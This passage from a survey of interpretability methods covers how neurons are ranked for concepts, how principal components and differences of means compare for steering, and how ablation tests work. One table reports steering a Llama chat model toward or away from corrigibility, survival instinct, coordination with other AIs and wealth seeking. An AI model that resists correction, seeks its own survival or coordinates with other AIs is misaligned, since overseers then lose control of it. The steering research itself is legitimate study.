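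| Probeless and intersection over union | 30% |
| Ridge and any other | 29% |
| Random and any other | below 3% |

Even the lower figures are well above chance, so the rankings reflect something in the data. But agreement between methods doesn't show that the top-ranked units are the right ones. All the methods use the same labelled words, with random words from other classes as negatives, so a flaw in those words can bias them all in the same way.

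Some of the methods are also similar to each other. Elastic net is lasso with an additional penalty, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could act as a voting bloc, and that a new method that finds entirely different neurons would score badly even if it were right. They consider the second problem more theoretical than practical as long as the methods are diverse. But the Gaussian ranking agreed least with the other methods, and Antverg and Belinkov had found it the best at choosing small sets of neurons for classification.

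Nor does disagreement prove a mistake. If 200 units carry a concept about equally well, two methods could choose different groups of 30 and both be right. Ridge shared few units with the other methods, but its top 30 gave 95 percent accuracy, against 92 percent for Probeless. (The classifier used for this test closely resembles ridge, which may have helped.)

### Labelling image neurons and checking new photographs

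One can also start from a neuron, find a label for whatever activates it, and test the label on new inputs. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, did this for the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of an image network. They had trained the network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, highways and skyscrapers. Their method, called *concept induction*, has four steps:

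1. Collect the images that activate the neuron to at least 80 percent of its maximum, and those that activate it to at most 20 percent.
2. Have a reasoning program search about two million categories derived from Wikipedia for a label that fits the objects in the first group but not those in the second.
3. Download up to 200 images from Google Images, using the label as the search term.
4. Confirm the label if at least 80 percent of the new images activate the neuron to at least 80 percent of its original maximum.

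The second column below gives the share of the original images that the label classifies correctly.

| Label | Fit to original images | New images of the label that activate the neuron | Images of other labels that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 99.4% | 89% | 29% |
| Building | 99.7% | 89% | 72% |
| Central reservation | 98.6% | 96% | 85% |
| Dishcloth and toaster | 99.9% | 16% | 39% |
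| Plank and casserole | 99.8% | 4% | 4% |

Every active neuron had a label that fitted more than 96 percent of its original images, but only 20 labels passed the test on new ones. With two million categories to choose from, the program could nearly always find one that happened to fit. The label "dishcloth and toaster" fitted one neuron's original images almost perfectly, yet the neuron responded more often to images of other things.

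The confirmation rule uses only images of the label itself, so "building" passes even though its neuron also responds to 72 percent of the other images. An earlier paper by the same group, *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), did not report responses to other labels. Of the 29 neurons it tested, 11 responded to more than 90 percent of the new images and 10 to fewer than 1 percent. A neuron that fires on everything would do as well as the first group, so their high response rates alone don't show that they are specific to their labels. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) addresses this by measuring how often images of other labels activate each neuron at several thresholds.

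Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) later tested the method on different data and a different network in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, compared with 19 in a 2024 version of the original study. On a separate fifth of the downloaded images, 29 of the 32 neurons responded significantly more strongly to images matching their label than to other images.

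The Mann–Whitney significance test is based on the same pairwise comparisons as the AUROC, so the reported test results can be converted to AUROCs. The published percentages imply that each test compared 20 images of the label with 1,260 others. With these sample sizes, the 29 neurons have AUROCs ranging from about 0.64, for "pole and handrail", to 0.94, for "crosswalk". All are better than chance, but the weakest would be poor detectors.

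One neuron labelled "snowy mountain" separates snowy mountains from other images with an AUROC of about 0.90. It counted as active for 95 percent of the snowy mountains and 53 percent of the other images, but its median activation was 5.99 on the mountains and only 0.23 on the others. The 53 percent must therefore include activations far below 80 percent of the maximum, so the AUROC is a better guide to how well the neuron tells the two groups apart.

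Neither test rules out that a label is too narrow. Six of the confirmed neurons are labelled "snowy mountain", one of the ten scenes the network learned to recognise. Others are labelled "toilet", "toilet tissue" and "bidet", all found in bathrooms, another of the ten scenes. A neuron that responds to bathrooms in general could pass the test for any of these three labels, because a photograph of a bidet, for example, usually shows a bathroom. Checking whether a neuron responds to bidets or to bathrooms would require photographs of bidets in a showroom and of bathrooms without a bidet.

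### Newer tests of significance and meaning

Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, search for concepts in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. The inputs were records of emergency hospital visits, and the concepts were diagnosis codes, from broad groups such as "diseases of the circulatory system" to specific conditions. They scored 192 units in each of 24 layers with two measures:

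saliency(i, j) = normalised mutual information between unit i and concept j

selectivity(i, j) = saliency(i, j) / (sum of unit i's saliencies over all concepts)

Saliency measures how closely a unit follows a concept, and selectivity is the share of the unit's total saliency that belongs to that concept. To test for chance results, the researchers shuffled the records' labels, keeping each record's diagnoses together, and corrected for the number of comparisons. Fewer than 1 percent of the units were significantly salient and selective for specific concepts. One of them, in the first layer, followed imbalances of salts and fluids more closely than dehydration, although the input table combines both in a single column.

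Knauer and colleagues also tried sparse probes, which found only some of the best unit-concept pairs and missed the most selective ones. They conclude that finding these pairs requires an exhaustive search. The probes may still have done their own task well, because a probe is trained to predict one concept, and this training does not reward choosing a unit that doesn't respond to other concepts.

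Selectivity also depends on the number of concepts included. A unit equally related to every concept would score 0.042 with the study's 24 broad groups but 0.003 with its 354 specific diagnoses. A high score shows a preference only among the listed concepts. The study tests TabPFN's own predictions on new patients but reports no such test for the selected units. It therefore provides evidence that the units' links to diagnoses are not due to chance, but it does not measure how well the units identify diagnoses in new records.

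*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) selects neurons for grammatical categories using one part of its data, then uses a separate part to train and test a classifier that predicts the next word's category from those neurons. It also compares the effect of disabling these neurons with that of disabling randomly chosen ones, a control that many earlier classification tests lacked.

Researchers can also test a description of a neuron by using it to search for that neuron. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) does something close to this with the learned features of sparse autoencoders, which it calls neurons. It starts with a written rule describing the tokens on which two features both fire, then gathers all the tokens that satisfy the rule and looks for the feature that corresponds to them. In 24 of 37 cases, the search found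 a third, much larger feature, and a language model judged 12 of the 23 it examined to mean something unrelated. For example, one rule described farming terms, but the search led to a feature for everyday nouns in German, French, Spanish and Portuguese.

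## Benchmarks comparing principal components with differences of means

The difference of means and the first principal component each give a direction, with one weight for every coordinate. Since 2025, several groups have compared the two methods on real language models. They tested whole directions in the residual stream rather than short lists of the coordinates with the largest weights, so their results are only indirect evidence about lists of neurons. If a method's direction misses the concept, its weights are misleading and the method is a poor choice for ranking neurons. But a direction can do well in these tests even if its weight is spread over thousands of coordinates that each matter little alone.

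The benchmarks use two kinds of test. In *detection*, researchers project new texts onto the direction and check whether texts with the concept score higher. In *steering*, they add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model generates text, and usually use another language model to judge whether the output expresses the concept.

### A benchmark of 500 concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 500 concepts, such as words related to fishing, in two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 72 positive and 72 negative training texts. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts by working the concept into its responses to ordinary instructions, and the Gemma model under study wrote the negative texts in response to other instructions. The test set also included hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in an unrelated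 sense.

They tested two versions of principal component analysis. The plain version subtracts the average of the positive activations from each one, then takes the first component. The other applies the method of Zou and colleagues to randomly paired activations. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and combine ratings for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
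|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| PCA on random pairwise differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Plain PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The difference of means did far better than either version of PCA at detection and about twice as well at steering. But all of these methods steered poorly compared with prompting the model to include the concept, which scored 0.894. The probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means but steered worse than plain PCA, so success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the other.

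The difference of means outperformed plain PCA at detection by a wider margin when the concept was rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives, so that about 1 percent of the texts were positive. In layer 10 of the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference of means and from 0.77 to 0.16 for plain PCA. Labelling every text positive gives an F1 of 0.67 when the sets are balanced, so PCA's 0.77 was only a modest improvement.

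Plain PCA was at a disadvantage because it received only centred positives, but the researchers found no significant difference when they used all the inputs instead. PCA probably did badly because they analysed the activations of every token, and tokens differ in many ways besides whether their text contains the concept. Random pairing does little to help, and the benchmark left out the template and last-token reading that Zou and colleagues use to direct the analysis towards the concept. The benchmark therefore shows that PCA does badly on loosely matched data, but provides little evidence about closely matched pairs.

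The sign of the component may matter too. *EasySteer* projects the positive and negative examples onto the component and reverses it if the positive examples have the lower average. AxBench's definitions of its two PCA methods include no such step. If every concept's component had an AUROC of 0.9 with the correct sign, but a third of them had the wrong sign, the average AUROC would be only 0.63.

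GPT-4o mini wrote the training positives but not the training negatives, so the difference of means may have gained an advantage by partly capturing GPT-4o mini's style. The hard negatives limit this advantage, because GPT-4o mini wrote those too. Still, a classifier that only counted words, without access to Gemma's activations, reached 0.914, so much of the task is easy.

### A theorem in favour of the mean

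Im and Li argue that the difference of means is provably the best steering vector. For pairs of activations h⁺ and h⁻, they look for the one vector v that brings the negatives closest to their positive partners:

L(v) = E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖²

The derivative, 2v − 2E(h⁺ − h⁻), is zero when v is the average difference, which proves the theorem. However, the result depends on measuring error by its square. If five pairs differ by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 in some coordinate, the best shift is 4 for squared error but 1 for absolute error. The objective also does not account for the model's output, so a coordinate that later layers never use counts as much as one that determines the answer.

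PCA is the solution to a similar problem. Write d_i for the difference in pair i, and suppose each pair can have its own amount c_i of a shared direction u. The direction that minimises

Σ ‖d_i − c_i u‖²

is the first principal component of the differences, without centring. The theorem favours the mean because it requires the same shift for every pair.

Their idealised example of PCA's failure, in which every pair differs by the same vector, also depends on centring. Without centring, the first component points exactly along that vector, and only the vector's length is lost.

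The experiments used a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. The two texts in each pair contained the same question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The table gives the average probability, in percent, of the answer showing the behaviour when the researchers added or subtracted each vector. They used validation questions to choose the multiplier.

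| Behaviour | Mean added | Mean subtracted | PCA added | PCA subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 85.7 | 24.3 | 64.3 | 51.5 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 23.3 | 64.5 | 63.0 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 | 13.9 | 46.7 | 24.3 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 65.1 | 31.9 | 50.8 | 41.3 |
| Awareness of being an AI | 64.9 | 14.4 | 36.2 | 32.6 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 22.1 | 54.5 | 33.7 |
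| Wealth seeking | 63.8 | 28.2 | 53.7 | 44.2 |

The mean difference did better in every case, but the vectors differed in length as well as direction. The PCA vectors have length 1, the mean difference keeps its natural length, and the multipliers run only from 0.5 to 3. If a mean difference had length 6, a PCA vector in the same direction would be at most half as long as the unscaled mean difference, even with the largest multiplier. Results from a third method, which used the weights of a classifier, suggest that length matters. On corrigibility, its vector had a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter, and it scored 79.5.

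Vector length does not fully explain the gap. When Im and Li plotted the corrigibility activations, the two sets separated along the mean difference but not along the PCA direction, and rescaling a vector cannot change that. The answer letters are a plausible cause. If the desired answer is A in half the questions and B in the other half, the differences within pairs contain a large "A minus B" component whose sign changes with the desired letter. Averaging cancels this component, but PCA picks it out as the main source of variation. PCA on the individual activations would find the same letter direction, which would explain why it steered almost exactly like PCA on the differences. Both averaged 53.0 over the seven behaviours when the vector was added, compared with 71.1 for the mean difference.

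GPT-4 rated responses to open-ended questions, with the multipliers fixed at +1 and −1. The mean vector had the largest effect on four behaviours and the classifier on the other three. However, a vector that moves negative examples to the right place can push positive ones too far. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the corrigible answer, adding the mean vector lowered that answer's probability by 44 points, compared with 1 point for PCA on the differences.

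### Two comparisons in which PCA did better

In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that PCA on paired differences was the strongest method overall. They steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing to answer. They used 16 prompts per target to compute each direction. A reply counted as a success if it expressed the target and remained readable.

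They also varied the text they took activations from and the tokens they read. For Gemma-2-9B, the success rates were:

| Text | Activation used | Difference of means | PCA on differences | PCA without subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last token | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Prompt only | Average | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Prompt and answer | Last token | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Prompt and answer | Average | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
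| Answer only | Last token | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Answer only | Average | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.06 |

PCA on differences did better than the difference of means in three conditions, worse in two and equally well in one, with an average lead of only 4 points. The choice of text and tokens mattered far more: depending on it, the difference of means scored from 0.32 to 0.79. Ye and colleagues argue that the best activations come from just before the model produces the target behaviour, when it is preparing to act. PCA without subtraction did poorly in every condition, as it did in AxBench.

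The methods differed less when the positive and negative prompts were more closely matched. In a further experiment, each positive prompt contained an instruction and three examples and stopped just before the target. The researchers first contrasted these with ordinary negative prompts. They then tried *tail subtraction*, in which the negative prompt is the positive prompt without its instruction and examples, leaving only the final question and the start of the answer. The two subtracted activations therefore come from the same place in the same sentence.

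| Model | Mean, ordinary negatives | PCA, ordinary negatives | Mean, tail subtraction | PCA, tail subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

PCA's average lead fell from 12 points to 3. Part of the remaining lead could be luck, because each score is the best over a grid of layers and strengths. When the researchers chose these settings on separate questions, the main result of their comparison of text sources held, but they did not compare PCA with the mean in this way.

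PCA's success here is surprising, because the paper describes the differences as centred, and centring removes a constant shift. The shift may have varied between pairs. If half the differences contain 0.5 times the concept direction and half contain 1.5 times, their variance along that direction after centring is a quarter of its squared length. Alternatively, "centred" may refer to subtracting each pair's midpoint, as the "Center PCA" option in *EasySteer* does.

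In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) also found that PCA performed better, using a different procedure. They averaged the activations over each text, centred the positives and used between 1 and 32 principal components, choosing the number separately for each concept. The table gives the average improvement over the unsteered model, across three models. "Shifted PCA" subtracts the average of the negatives from the positives before finding the main direction, so it keeps the shift between the two sets.

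| Benchmark | Difference of means | PCA | Shifted PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 AxBench concepts | +143% | +193% | +119% |
| Emotions | +236% | +249% | +229% |
| Personality traits | +18% | +20% | +11% |

The lead for emotions and personality is small, and on Gemma the mean difference did better at both. The method could also use more than one principal component, and on Gemma it kept just one for only 16 of the 50 AxBench concepts. Using several components requires a rule for combining them into one vector. If that rule is to project the mean difference onto them, the result is a filtered mean difference, which needs labels, unlike plain PCA.

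The order reversed in a test of five concepts in 20-turn conversations. In the first three turns, 36 percent of replies steered with the difference of means were both fluent and on the concept, compared with 9 percent for PCA. By the last three turns, the figures had fallen to 10 and 4 percent. Steering with the difference of means increasingly produced repetitive text, while steering with PCA kept the text fluent but rarely introduced the concept.

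### Differences that could explain the clash

The four comparisons gave PCA quite different data:

| Study | What PCA received | Activations read | Higher steering scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Centred positives, or random differences | Every token | Mean |
| Im and Li | Differences between two answers to the same question | At the answer | Mean |
| Ye and colleagues | Differences between positive and negative prompts | Last token, or average over tokens | PCA, narrowly |
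| Xenos and colleagues | Centred positives, up to 32 components | Average over tokens | PCA for single replies, mean in long conversations |

Token position probably explains part of the difference between the first and last rows, which share many concepts. Averaging over a text removes much of the variation between individual words, so PCA has a better chance of finding what the text is about. Using several components also helps, because the concept no longer has to be the largest source of variation. The studies also scale the vectors differently. Wu and colleagues give every direction the same length before choosing a strength, and Xenos and colleagues set the strength relative to each token's activation, so unequal vector lengths don't affect their comparisons as they do Im and Li's.

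How the two methods compare depends on what varies between pairs, not just on whether the data are paired. Im and Li's pairs share a question but differ in the answer letter, which can be a larger and more variable difference than the behaviour. Tail subtraction leaves less variation between pairs, and the two methods then perform similarly. The difference of means is therefore safer when unrelated differences vary and cancel out. PCA becomes competitive when the concept accounts for most of the remaining variation.

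The mean has the opposite weakness, because it keeps every unrelated difference that is constant. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares prompts modified along six dimensions, including risk and effort. The six mean differences pointed largely the same way, because each contained a signal that someone had modified the prompt. Trained probes found separate directions, with an average cosine of 0.05 between them in the largest model.

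Xenos and colleagues demonstrated the problem by deliberately introducing a confound. For ten AxBench concepts, they drew about 90 percent of the examples from one cluster of topics. The steering vector was the concept's average minus the average over all concepts. Its cosine similarity with the topic direction rose to 0.85, and its steering score fell from 0.57 to 0.31. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.58.

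Their own method combines averages with covariances. For a target concept t, it computes

A = S_t − r × (average S of the other concepts)

where S measures how widely a concept's activations spread around the overall average, and r sets how strongly to penalise directions shared with other concepts. The method keeps the part of the mean difference that lies along the leading eigenvectors of A. With the planted topic, it scored 0.54 without using topic labels, and its vector had a cosine of only 0.07 with the topic direction. Adding this filter to an ordinary difference of means raised AxBench scores by 0.28 to 0.36, far more than the gap between the mean and PCA. The choice between the two is thus less important than removing what they both pick up by mistake.

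### Detection, steering and the weights themselves

Neither method is necessarily the best detector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports cases where the two sets of activations overlap considerably along the mean difference, but a linear classifier separates them fairly well. Projecting activations onto either method's direction discards information in other directions that a classifier can use to cancel noise.

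That extra precision may not transfer to new data. Beaglehole and colleagues compared PCA on differences with single-layer classifiers for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported model statements). On new question-and-answer examples, PCA reached 77 percent accuracy and logistic regression 93 percent. On a broader set of hallucinations, the same directions reached 80 percent for PCA and 71 percent for logistic regression. The experiment did not include a difference of means.

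Steering results are even less informative about the individual weights. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the behavioural effects of mean differences and first principal components. The standardised difference between their effects was below 0.27 in every case, even for two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 (an angle of 123 degrees). The paper concludes that many different directions can have the same effect. The scores could also be similar because neither vector had much effect, but the conclusion is geometrically possible. Two vectors 123 degrees apart each have a cosine of 0.48 with the direction halfway between them, and the model might respond mainly to that shared part. The largest weights in either vector could then belong to coordinates that don't contribute to the change in behaviour.

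## Experiments that remove or change the selected neurons

Steering with a whole vector reveals little about its individual weights, so researchers need to test a list of neurons separately. They usually do this by ablation, switching off the listed neurons while the model runs and measuring which abilities it loses. The result depends on which value replaces each activation and on what they compare the damage with. Studies that made different choices have drawn conflicting conclusions.

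### Three ways to switch off a neuron

*Zero ablation* sets a neuron's activation to zero. *Mean ablation* sets it to the neuron's average over many inputs. *Swapped-input ablation*, also called activation patching, replaces it with the neuron's activation on a second input, which usually differs from the first only in the property under study. If the first input is "The keys on the cabinet", the second might be "The key on the cabinet", which changes the correct verb from "are" to "is".

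Suppose two units each rise by 1 when a concept is present, but unit A has a high activation on every input. On an input with the concept, ablation changes them as follows:

| | With the concept | Without it | Change from zeroing | Change from averaging | Change from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 20.5 | 19.5 | −20.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Unit B | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

The two units carry the same information about the concept, but zeroing changes unit A about twenty times as much as the other. Later layers have only received values near 20 from unit A, so they may fail on any input, with or without the concept. In the residual stream, zeroing unit A also rescales the other coordinates, because most transformers divide the stream by its overall size before each layer. If unit A shares the stream with 100 coordinates of size 1, zeroing it cuts the sum of squares from about 520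 to 100, and the next layer receives every other coordinate 2.3 times as large as before. Zeroing a usually inactive neuron does less harm, since zero is a normal value for it.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that activations are seldom zero. If performance drops after a neuron is set to zero, the cause may be the loss of the information it carried or the use of a value the model seldom produces. They consider mean ablation less harmful, but it can cause the same problem. For example, if one neuron is on whenever another is off, setting both to their averages creates a combination that never occurs. They prefer swapping in activations from another input because the model does produce those values. But swapping removes only the information that differs between the two inputs. Replacing "keys"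 with "key" can test whether a neuron matters for grammatical number, but not whether it matters for recognising nouns, because both words are nouns.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

If a model fails at a task after losing a set of neurons, the set was *necessary* for the task, at least under that kind of ablation. If the model performs as well as before, it may still use those neurons. For example, when two neurons do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both may destroy the ability. Such duplication might explain why removing single neurons had so little effect in the largest Pythia model.

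A set is *sufficient* if the model can still do the task when everything outside the set is ablated, and *specific* if removing it harms that task but not others. The three properties are easy to confuse, but a set can have some without the others. For example, the set of all a model's neurons is necessary and sufficient for every task the model can do, but not specific to any of them.

Showing that a list is necessary and specific takes several comparisons, each of which tests a different explanation of the damage:

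| Comparison | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Random units | Removing this many units always does this much harm |
| Low-ranked units | The ranking has nothing to do with importance |
| Low-ranked units with equally large activations | The harm comes from the size of the change |
| Unrelated tasks | The model is worse at everything |

Random units are a weak control if the selection method favours unusual ones. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units, ten of which have enormous activations. A random sample of 1 percent of the units would include at least one of the ten in only about one draw in ten, whereas a ranked list might contain them all. Removing the listed units would then do far more harm than removing random ones, even if the ten had nothing to do with the concept.

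### The dispute over a "language network"

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing brain activity when people read sentences with activity when they read lists of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same contrast to language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They used 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 words long, and recorded the output of every transformer block, so the units are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Llama 3 8B has 131,072 such units, 4,096 in each of 32 layers. They ranked the units by their t statistic and called the top ones the model's language network.

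They then zeroed between 0.125 and 1 percent of the units in ten models. Removing 0.125 percent markedly lowered performance on three collections of language tasks, with a standardised difference of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. After losing 1 percent, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", but it still completed the sentence correctly when random units were removed instead.

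Hanna and colleagues object that the contrast may have picked out outliers, units whose activations are up to 20 times as large as those of others in the same layer. Storing the values of these units less precisely can ruin a model. Their activations tend to differ greatly between any two sets of inputs, and zeroing them could harm any ability, not just the one tested.

The objection is plausible, but large activations alone do not put a unit on the list, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by t, which does not depend on a unit's scale. An outlier would also have to respond differently to sentences and non-words. This is quite possible, since the two sets differ in many ways besides grammar and meaning, including how predictable each word is. Counting the outliers on the list would help settle this, as would removing low-ranked units with equally large activations.

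The random control cannot settle this question, and neither can the three collections of tasks, because they all test language. The damage was much greater for judging whether a sentence is acceptable and whether a review is positive than for two tasks about what follows from a text. This might mean that the units are specific to some aspects of language, but a model that starts near chance on a task also has little accuracy to lose.

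Hanna and colleagues also argue that ablation can reveal necessary units without finding all the relevant ones. Their alternative is a *circuit*, a small part of the network that can do the task by itself. They treat each attention head and each MLP block as a node and look for the connections between nodes that matter most. To test a circuit, they run the model on the original input but give every connection outside the circuit its value from a swapped input. They then calculate the circuit's faithfulness,

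F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

where m is the full model's score, m_C is the score with only the circuit intact, and m_0 is the score when everything comes from the swapped input. If the full model prefers the correct verb by 0.8, the swapped input gives −0.8 and the circuit gives 0.56, then F = 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. They required at least this much from each circuit.

They found circuits for ten tasks in each of five models. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as verb agreement and plurals, and five concerned its use, such as recalling capitals and tracking objects. On average, the circuits contained about 0.7 to 3 percent of the connections, depending on the task. The median overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was only 0.15 between two form tasks and 0.11 between a form task and a use task. If a model had a single language network, the circuits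 for form tasks should overlap heavily. However, these circuits did one another's tasks better than they did the use tasks, which suggests some shared machinery.

These circuits are sufficient for their tasks, but they don't show which neurons matter, because an MLP block with thousands of neurons counts as one node. Two tasks could share a connection to a block while using different neurons inside it. The verb agreement experiment described in the first section held all but a chosen set of neurons at their averages, which comes closer to testing whether a list of neurons is sufficient.

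### Units for arithmetic and for other people's beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues had also looked for units that support demanding reasoning and *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. The evidence was mixed, with significant effects in three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for theory of mind. Two of these researchers then contributed to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a larger test on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models with 3 to 90 billion parameters.

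To find theory-of-mind units, Jamaa and colleagues contrasted ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten stories about photographs that no longer match reality. To find reasoning units, they contrasted hard sums with easy ones. They zeroed the top 1 percent of units, the bottom 1 percent or a random 1 percent, drawing the random units 15 times for each model. On three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three mathematical reasoning benchmarks, removing the top units did not harm performance significantly more than removing the others. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the bottom units harmed it significantly more than removing the top or random ones. The method also failed to find units specific to theory of mind, since removing the arithmetic units lowered accuracy on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

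These results show that a contrast can produce a list without finding the units that matter. They are weaker evidence that no such units exist, because both contrasts were poor. With ten stories on each side, a unit whose true standardised difference is 0.5 has an expected t of 1.1. Even if none of the 131,072 units in a model the size of Llama 3 8B truly differed between the two sides, the top 1 percent would have t values above 2.5, so units that score high by chance could easily keep such a unit off the list. With 240 inputs on each side, as in the language study, its expected t would be 5.5. In the arithmetic contrast, both sides consist of sums, so a unit that the model needs equally for every sum would not stand out.

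The bottom units may not have been a neutral control either. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the units with the lowest activation for the task. If these are the units with the most negative contrast, they respond strongly to the control inputs, and there is no reason to expect them to be unimportant. Units with scores closest to zero would be a better comparison.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used that comparison along with much larger sets of inputs. They had GPT-5 write 100 examples for each type of story, 1,400 in all, modelled on materials that had worked in brain studies. The stories concerned false beliefs, economic games, moral intentions and what speakers mean. From these, they derived eight ways of choosing units. They kept only units with a statistically significant contrast, up to 1 percent of the total, and zeroed them in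 20 models. As a control, they zeroed the same number of units with the smallest contrasts.

Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 on the scale of the study's statistical model, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 to 0.35. This drop was 0.06 larger than the drop from removing the control units, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.11. If these are log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of model, an accuracy of 70 percent would fall by about 5.5 percentage points after removal of the selected units and about 4 after removal of the control units. Roughly three-quarters of the drop therefore did not depend on the ranking, and without the control, researchers could easily have mistaken all of it for evidence about theory of mind.

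The small remaining effect came mainly from three of the eight selection methods, two based on false beliefs and one on economic games. Selecting units with stories about what speakers mean produced no such effect, which Tsvilodub and colleagues find puzzling because the tasks included tests of implied meaning. The units were also not clearly specific to implied meaning or theory of mind. Removing them caused no credible drop on two general language benchmarks, but the results were too uncertain to show that tests of implied meaning suffered more. Removing them also impaired the models' ability to track which object is in which box about as much as it impaired theory of mind. False-belief stories often involve objects that someone has moved, so the selected units may help the model keep track of things in general.

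Larger sets of stories may explain why Tsvilodub and colleagues found an effect where Jamaa and colleagues found none, but the two studies also used different models, benchmarks, and ways of reading the models' answers. Jamaa and colleagues checked the answer each model generated, while Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the probabilities of the available answers, which can reveal a preference that does not appear in the generated answer.

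### Closely matched sentences

Comparing sentences that differ in only one respect might avoid some of these problems. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 points of English grammar. In seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they ranked residual stream units by the difference in their responses to the two versions. They used half the pairs to choose the units and the other half to check whether the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

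| Units removed | Replacement value | Accuracy drop, top units | Accuracy drop, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34% | 0.97% |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61% | 1.68% |
| 1% | Average | 7.88% | 5.82% |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17% | 12.72% |

Removing the top 0.5 percent of units does more than five times as much harm as removing the same number at random, but removing the top 5 percent does only 1.2 times as much. This is probably because losing any 5 percent of the units damages the model so badly that the choice of units hardly matters. The longer list also includes units with weaker contrasts. Evidence for a list is therefore more convincing if the list is short, and studies should report results for several lengths.

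The drop varied widely between models. With 1 percent removed, it was 20.9 percent for Gemma and 12.7 percent for Mistral, but only 0.8 percent for DeepSeek. Excluding Gemma and Mistral lowers the average from 7.6 to 3.9 percent.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also checked whether their method selects the same outliers whatever the concept. They took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random and ran the search on two separate halves of the data. The two lists shared 1.03 percent of their units, almost exactly the 1 percent expected by chance. With the real labels, the lists shared between 63 and 95 percent, depending on the point of grammar. Large activations alone are therefore not enough to get a unit listed, which weakens the outlier objection to this way of ranking. The lists could still include an outlier that responds to grammatical errors, and zeroing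 it could do unrelated harm.

The experiment with average values is a poor test of that possibility. As the paper describes the procedure, the researchers calculated a single average over all units in all layers and assigned it to every ablated unit, so an outlier that normally has a value of 20 would not be set to 20. In five of the seven models this average was close to zero, and the results were almost perfectly correlated with those from zeroing. The greater harm from removing random units probably comes mainly from GPT-2 XL and Gemma, where the correlation was weaker. Giving each unit its own average would be a more informative test.

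Across the 67 points of grammar, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how well the lists from the two halves agreed and how much removing the listed units harmed the model. A search can therefore find the same units reliably even if the model barely depends on them.

The lists suggest that units can serve more than one rule. Lists for different kinds of agreement, such as between subject and verb or between determiner and noun, shared 15 to 23 percent of their units, compared with 6 to 8 percent for agreement and other grammar. The researchers note that further experiments are needed to show how much the shared units matter. One way to measure how specific the subject–verb agreement units are would be to remove them and test the model on unrelated grammar.

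### Raising and lowering personality neurons

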